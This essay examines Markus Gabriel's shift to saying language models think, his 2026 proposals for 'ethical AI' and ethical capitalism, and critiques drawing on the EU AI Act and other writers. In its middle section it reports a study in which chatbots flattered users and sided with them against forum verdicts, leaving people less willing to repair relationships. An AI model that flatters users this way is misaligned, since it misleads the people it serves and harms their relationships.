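The two studies suggest that a model can match or beat many people, perhaps including many professionals, at responding to a written account of an emotional problem. They do not support the claim about "all psychotherapists put together". Nobody has tested a model against the combined knowledge of these professions, and part of a model's knowledge comes from books and articles their members wrote.

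### What Gabriel gave up and what he kept

Near the end of the extract, Gabriel criticizes his fellow philosophers for persistently trying to set human limits that AI will supposedly never cross. He writes that these attempts now seem like "desperate incantations" against a development nobody can stop. He does not mention there that he had set such limits himself, for compassion and empathy, in the chapter on military AI.

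He has been more open about this elsewhere. According to Jelinek, Gabriel now speaks of the "previous Markus", who argued that a model of thinking is no more thinking than a map is the territory. A simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, but a model aircraft is still an aircraft, and a simulation can sometimes carry out the very operation it simulates. If a language model discovers relations and produces new forms, there is little point in calling this mere simulation. Gabriel now says that language models think without being conscious. Jelinek is reporting a conversation at second hand, but his account agrees with "These things think" in the report from Cologne.

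Gabriel has changed his mind about whether machines think. His essay *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, for the website Edge, described AI roughly as "models of thought processes", and in January 2024 the summary of his Munich talk still expressed doubt about its intelligence. He now treats thinking as more like addition, which a computer can actually perform, than like rain, which it can only simulate.

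The FAZ extract alone would not show a reversal in Gabriel's position. He could have accepted that models recognise emotional patterns even when he wrote *Der Sinn des Denkens*. He still writes that human relationships have a lived dimension of touch, gaze and bodily sensation. AI models cannot take part in it and can only simulate digitally the way people mirror one another's emotions. He also still defines intelligence as he did before and denies that the systems are conscious. In the headline of a recent interview (Frank, *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*), he says that AI systems are unassailably more efficient than people, which extends what he said about chess programs in 2018.

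The change requires Gabriel to revise the premises of his old theory as well as its conclusion. He had held that thinking is a sense and that a sense requires a living body. If language models think, at least one of those claims is false. He could say that thinking is a sense in animals but takes another form in machines, or that some senses need no living tissue. Either way, the word "thinking" no longer refers essentially to something biological, and he has accepted much of what functionalists say about the mind in general, but only for thinking. He can still hold that consciousness is biological, because he now separates it from thinking.

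His remarks about subjectivity make even that line less clear. When the interviewer for the Gulbenkian Foundation asked whether AI already develops subjectivities, he answered "Absolutely". He explained that AI spreads human subjectivity across large networks, because our ideas are in the data and humanity as a whole now answers our questions. He may mean only that a model carries traces of many human subjects, as a library does. But he also speaks of "AI subjectivities", which have "a kind of body" made of light, electricity and rare earths, and calls "distributed subjectivity" a whole new form. If he means that a model is a subject in its own right, he needs to explain how something can be a subject without being conscious. By the standard of his 2024 book, the model would also have to be capable of being wrong, and the invented court ruling would be its own error.

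In Jelinek's account, Gabriel changed his mind partly because people keep naming an ability that machines will never have, engineers build a machine that has it, and people then name another. Gabriel sees this as an attempt to keep humans special. That record is a good reason to distrust predictions about what machines cannot do, but it is much weaker evidence about consciousness, because no engineer has built a machine that others could confirm is conscious. Gabriel can therefore mock the old claims about what machines cannot do and still consistently deny that models feel anything. But a critic could call this denial one more attempt to keep humans special. To answer, he would have to return to the arguments about living bodies that he used when he thought machines could not think.

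## His 2026 proposals for ethical AI and regulation, and the objections to them

Gabriel's main argument in *Ethische Intelligenz*, which Ullstein published in February 2026, is that if language models detect feelings that people overlook in themselves, developers can use that ability to make people morally better. Two years earlier, in Munich, he had proposed an AI system for studying moral thinking. Now he wanted everyday technology to include AI that helps people improve morally, and companies to make money from it.

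He calls this ethical AI, in contrast to an "ethics of AI" that judges or restricts the technology from outside. In a passage from the book that Lüber quotes, he predicts a "dialogical atmospheric machine" that is part of daily life and constantly reflects, corrects and expands us. In its announcement of an evening with Gabriel on 8 June, phil.COLOGNE (2026) described the plan more soberly. It said we should use our data to clarify our society's values, with the help of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). The agents would understand those values and support us morally as well as technically.

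### From feelings to moral judgement

In the extract that the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed in January, Gabriel argues that ethics begins when we learn to express our feelings, because only then can we tell which impulses to follow and which to hold back. Someone who keeps losing his temper has to learn restraint, while someone afraid to express her needs in a relationship may suffer for her silence. A system that finds emotional patterns in what such people write could identify the feeling for them, and they could then decide what to do about it.

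This much is plausible, since a man who has typed three furious messages to a colleague may well benefit if a chatbot remarks that he sounds hurt and asks whether he wants to send a fourth. But knowing what one feels is different from knowing what is right. A landlord may understand that a tenant irritates him and still not know whether raising the rent would be fair. Self-control can also serve bad ends, since a patient swindler does more damage than an impulsive one. Gabriel says that we control our impulses in order to live together by objective rules. In his account of feelings, he explains how AI could help people keep such rules, but not how it could help them find the right ones.

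In the FAZ, Gabriel also calls for an ethics "that can be translated into software", though he had earlier denied, in the chapter on military AI, that anyone could program moral insight or compassion. He could defend this change by arguing that a language model learns from examples, so it may pick up moral distinctions that no programmer could write down as rules. That is a good reply to the point about programming, but it does not remove his other worry from the chapter, that a model merely learns the values people already have.

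### Ethical capitalism and the market for flattery

Gabriel expects companies to build ethical AI because he thinks it will be profitable. He had set out the economic argument in *Gutes tun* (2024), which, according to its subtitle, is about how ethical capitalism can save democracy. The English edition, *Doing Good* (2026), appeared a month after the AI book. According to its publisher, Gabriel wants to keep capitalism but have companies earn their profits by doing good. He thinks businesses that solve real problems and respect the planet's limits will do better in the long term than those that exploit people or nature. His proposals include ethics departments in companies and votes for children, and one chapter is about the ethics of AI. Dawn's *‘Ethical Capitalism’ needed in modern world* (2025) reports a lecture in Tokyo in which he presented ethical capitalism as the answer to an "authoritarian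 capitalism" that he said was still to come.

In the FAZ, he applies the theory to AI. Companies, from start-ups to technology giants, would become "laboratories of moral innovation" and create value from moral insights they gain in practice. He reads the sentence "Property entails obligations" in Germany's constitution as describing an opportunity, not a burden. He thinks the country's social market economy, which combines free markets with social protection, needs an update but no change of system. His most concrete product example is a social network designed on ethical principles from the start, as an alternative to today's "disinformation platforms".

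One difficulty is that a moral insight is hard to own. Suppose a company pays for research and discovers that its hiring software treats mothers unfairly. Once it publishes the result, every competitor can correct the same fault without paying for the research. The company may gain a better reputation and sell the improved software, but most of the benefit goes to others. Markets usually produce too little of such goods. This supports the case for the public funding Gabriel also wants, and is a reason to doubt that profit alone will drive moral progress.

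Customers may also prefer a product that makes them worse. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided the writer was wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

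The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

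This is a serious problem for the claim that ethical AI will be profitable. People wanted to return to the same chatbot that left them less willing to apologise, so a company competing for users has a motive to build it. Gabriel can answer that he means the long term, and a person whose friendships keep failing may eventually stop trusting a chatbot that always agreed with her. But she would first have to realise that its advice had contributed, which is difficult when it keeps telling her she is right.

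The experiments also partly support him. They show that a chatbot's design affects how people behave towards one another, which he assumes throughout his programme. But the researchers compared the two versions only with each other, so the experiments do not show that the critical version made anyone better than they would have been without a chatbot.

### A fund, a centre and new alliances

Gabriel wants public funding to supplement the market. In the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung he proposes a European "ethics tech" funding programme for start-ups that build ethical principles into technology. He also wants a European centre for ethical AI innovation, modelled on the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. It would invest in companies that treat ethics as a chance to innovate. Besides money, he says, these companies need computing power, shared data stores, test laboratories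 and an attractive European market.

Gabriel's third proposal is for Europe to form alliances with other countries to develop ethical AI. He observes that the United States and China dominate AI and that Europe has fallen behind, and he hopes these alliances can help it catch up. He considers India the best example of the opportunity and also names Japan, Brazil, Chile, Canada and Australia. He warns Europeans against simply invoking "European values" in these partnerships and says the exchange should make those values concrete. The publisher's description of *Ethische Intelligenz* on Schweitzer Online refers more bluntly to "unscrupulous" American and Chinese corporations.

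The proposals address a real obstacle, since a start-up cannot train a large model without computing power. But the extract contains no budget, and the centre would need a way to tell ethical companies from those that only advertise their ethics. It is hard to check whether a chatbot has improved its users' moral judgement, and Gabriel proposes no measure. Cheng and colleagues recorded how willing people were to make amends after a quarrel, which could be a starting point. Even that measure would mislead in some cases, for example when a user has good reason to leave a violent partner.

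### What the AI Act contains

Gabriel expects little from regulation, although he says it is not superfluous. He writes that the genie has long been out of the bottle and no regulation will change that. He argues that the large corporations, nearly all of them American, exploit every grey area of data protection and can easily afford the fines the EU sometimes imposes. He also says the AI Act came "shortly before" the revolution in language models, so it does not yet deal with consciousness, feelings or our inner life.

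He is wrong about the date. The European Commission proposed the regulation in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and his criticism would fit that draft fairly well. But the European Parliament did not pass the law until March 2024, more than 15 months after the release. By then the legislators had added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. Providers must document how these models work and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet these duties, which lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks.

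He is also wrong about the content. Article 5 bans AI systems that distort people's decisions through subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or through deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The German version contains the word *Bewusstsein*, which Gabriel says is missing. The same article bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans took effect in February 2025, almost a year before the FAZ printed his text. The 2021 draft already defined emotion recognition and required that people be told when a system was analysing their emotions.

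A narrower version of his criticism would be correct, because the legislators thought mainly about cameras and microphones that read feelings, and much less about people who confide them to a machine. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. In guidelines of February 2025, the Commission applied the same limit to the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, so systems that analyse the emotions in written text fall outside it. Yet written text is what most people give a chatbot, and it is the source of the emotional knowledge that worries Gabriel. The ban on manipulation does cover chatbots, but only above the threshold of significant harm. A chatbot that flatters a lonely man every evening until he stops calling his friends might never reach that threshold.

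The evidence on fines is closer to Gabriel's claim. In May 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record under European privacy law, but Meta made that much profit in about twelve days that year. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For Meta in 2023, the maximum would have been about $4 billion, or between five and six weeks' profit, a significant sum but one the company could afford.

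However, the EU can do more than impose fines. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models had taken effect on 2 August. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself and restrict its access to the European market, which would cost a provider far more than a fine. An earlier Italian case suggests that such measures work. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks and brought it back with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. The order changed the product, although, as Gabriel would point out, it did not stop the development of AI. Two months earlier, the same authority had acted against Replika, a companion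 chatbot, because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It did so under general data protection law, which applies to what people confide whether they say it or type it.

Gabriel's own programme needs rules of this kind. If customers prefer chatbots that flatter them, a company that builds a more critical one will lose business to a company that doesn't, unless the law sets limits for both. He writes that the aim is the ability to shape technology and "not control", but in this case control would protect the companies he wants to encourage.

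### Whose morality?

In a March 2026 interview with Die Welt, summarised by Perlentaucher, Gabriel described AI as a mirror that shows us how we are and how we can be. Showing people how they could be better requires a moral standard, and his earlier Munich proposal did not say who would choose it.

Gabriel has an answer in principle, because he believes in moral facts that hold for everyone. On that view, ethical AI should teach what is right, and asking whose morality it teaches makes no more sense than asking whose arithmetic a calculator uses. But people can check a calculator's results, and it is less clear how they would check a moral claim. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his earlier book on universal values, *Moral Progress in Dark Times*, Gabriel does not discuss how we know moral claims or what makes them true. An author defending the existence of moral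 facts can leave those questions open, but the developer of a system that corrects people cannot, because the system has to give users some answer.

Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether she ought to give up her job to care for her father. In Germany, India and Japan, many people would say she owes him this, and many others in each country would disagree. There may be a fact about what she should do, but developers have no agreed method for discovering it, and they still have to decide whether the system recommends an answer, presents several or only asks her questions. Gabriel's international alliances could help here, since partners from different traditions may notice assumptions that Europeans take for granted. They would help less if they included only the "like-minded" partners he writes about in the FAZ.

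Two writers who discuss Gabriel's ideas have raised versions of this problem. gsohn, who sympathises with him, warns that a model is built around its developers' definition of success and that the numbers it produces can hide a value judgement. Jelinek accepts that AI may recognise moral patterns across more cultures and institutions than any individual could survey, and that it may expose neglected interests. But he argues that recognising a moral problem, such as a policy that harms a group, does not give a system the right to decide what society should do about it, and that the system bears no responsibility for the consequences. He therefore wants its values and uncertainties to be public and open to challenge.

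This is the most useful objection to the programme, because Gabriel could accept it and keep most of what he wants. According to Lüber, he already speaks of an ongoing conversation between human and machine intelligence, and people can disagree in a conversation. But this is a fair check only if users notice that the system is steering them, which would be difficult with a machine that corrects us "incessantly". In the Welt interview, Gabriel says that freedom "is shifted" if the mirror is well built, and adds that it is still "suboptimal". He may mean that people become free in a new way once they understand their impulses, or that some of their choices move to whoever designs the mirror. Perlentaucher's summary, which describes an ethical capitalism that "forces" us to be good, is closer to the second reading.

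### The Cologne panel and other critics

On 12 June 2026 Gabriel discussed AI at phil.cologne with the science journalist Sibylle Anderl, the China analyst Antonia Hmaidi, the media scholar Roberto Simanowski and the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff. The television presenter Gert Scobel moderated the discussion, which *At phil.COLOGNE 2026* (Mühlhoff, 2026) lists as "a long night" and which lasted three hours, according to Bos. The headline of Bos's report suggests Gabriel said there that he wants to leave moral questions to AI. If he did, he went beyond the festival's summary of his book, in which AI agents only support people's moral progress, and dropped his earlier view that ethics must not be delegated to machines.

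Mühlhoff objects to the AI industry on political grounds. On his website, he introduces a conversation on Swiss television in which he warned of the growing ties between technology companies and the state and of fascist tendencies around influential people in AI (Mühlhoff 2026, *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*). He calls AI a "technology for sorting people". He does not direct this criticism at Gabriel, but it applies to Gabriel's programme. A system that helps a man control his temper has to record that he has trouble controlling it, and an employer could use that record to reject him or an insurer to charge him more. Better intentions at the company that collects the data offer little protection if another company buys it or a government demands access.

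Gabriel shares some of this diagnosis. In the FAZ he mentions military and surveillance uses of AI, and in Tokyo he warned of authoritarian capitalism. His remedy is a European alternative with better aims. Mühlhoff's description of AI suggests that this would not be enough, because a European system could sort people just as efficiently as an American one. To answer this objection, Gabriel would have to say which emotional data an ethical system should never store, but he sets no such limit in the FAZ extract.

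Simanowski's book on machine ethics, *Todesalgorithmus* (2020), appeared long before the panel, so it is not a response to Gabriel's proposals either. It deals with self-driving cars, whose makers have to decide in advance whom a car should protect if it cannot avoid an accident. A human driver reacts in a fraction of a second, and a court can consider the circumstances afterwards, but a manufacturer decides for thousands of cars before any of them leaves the factory. The same would be true of a moral adviser with millions of users. Gabriel hopes to spread moral insight through technology, but moral error would spread just as fast. A friend's bad advice about a marriage harms one couple, while a widely used system with a mistaken view of marriage would give the same bad advice everywhere.

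Rüdiger Safranski, a philosopher known for his biographies of German thinkers, objects to treating AI as if it were human. In Schütt (2026), *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten*, he complains that we approach it too naively and submissively. In *The Fourth Offence*, he counts AI as an insult to human pride, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. He answers that people, unlike algorithms, are conscious, perceive emotions, reflect on their behaviour and decide freely. *»Die Vierte Kränkung«*, Spektrum's review of the book's German edition, sums up his theme as AI's inability to be human, feel empathy or have *Geist* (mind).

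None of these summaries presents the argument as a criticism of Gabriel, and he agrees with the part about consciousness. His dismissal of supposedly permanent limits is a fair reply to a prediction about what machines can do, but it does not address the worry about submissiveness. Gabriel writes in the FAZ that we must follow a "call" to ethical intelligence that already comes from AI systems themselves, though not always from their developers. A language model produces such a call because people wrote the texts it learned from and others trained it to answer politely. Treating the call as the machine's own humanises AI in the way Safranski criticises, and makes it harder to see who is responsible for what the machine recommends.

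Gabriel defended his programme again in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger in December. According to the newspaper's summary of Frank's interview, *Philosoph Markus Gabriel*, he explains why AI can improve our moral judgement and where the technology's limits should lie. This is consistent with his mockery of philosophers who set limits for AI, because they were predicting what it would never be able to do, while he is discussing what people should allow it to do. If such a limit is expensive to follow, companies will keep to it more reliably when somebody enforces it.
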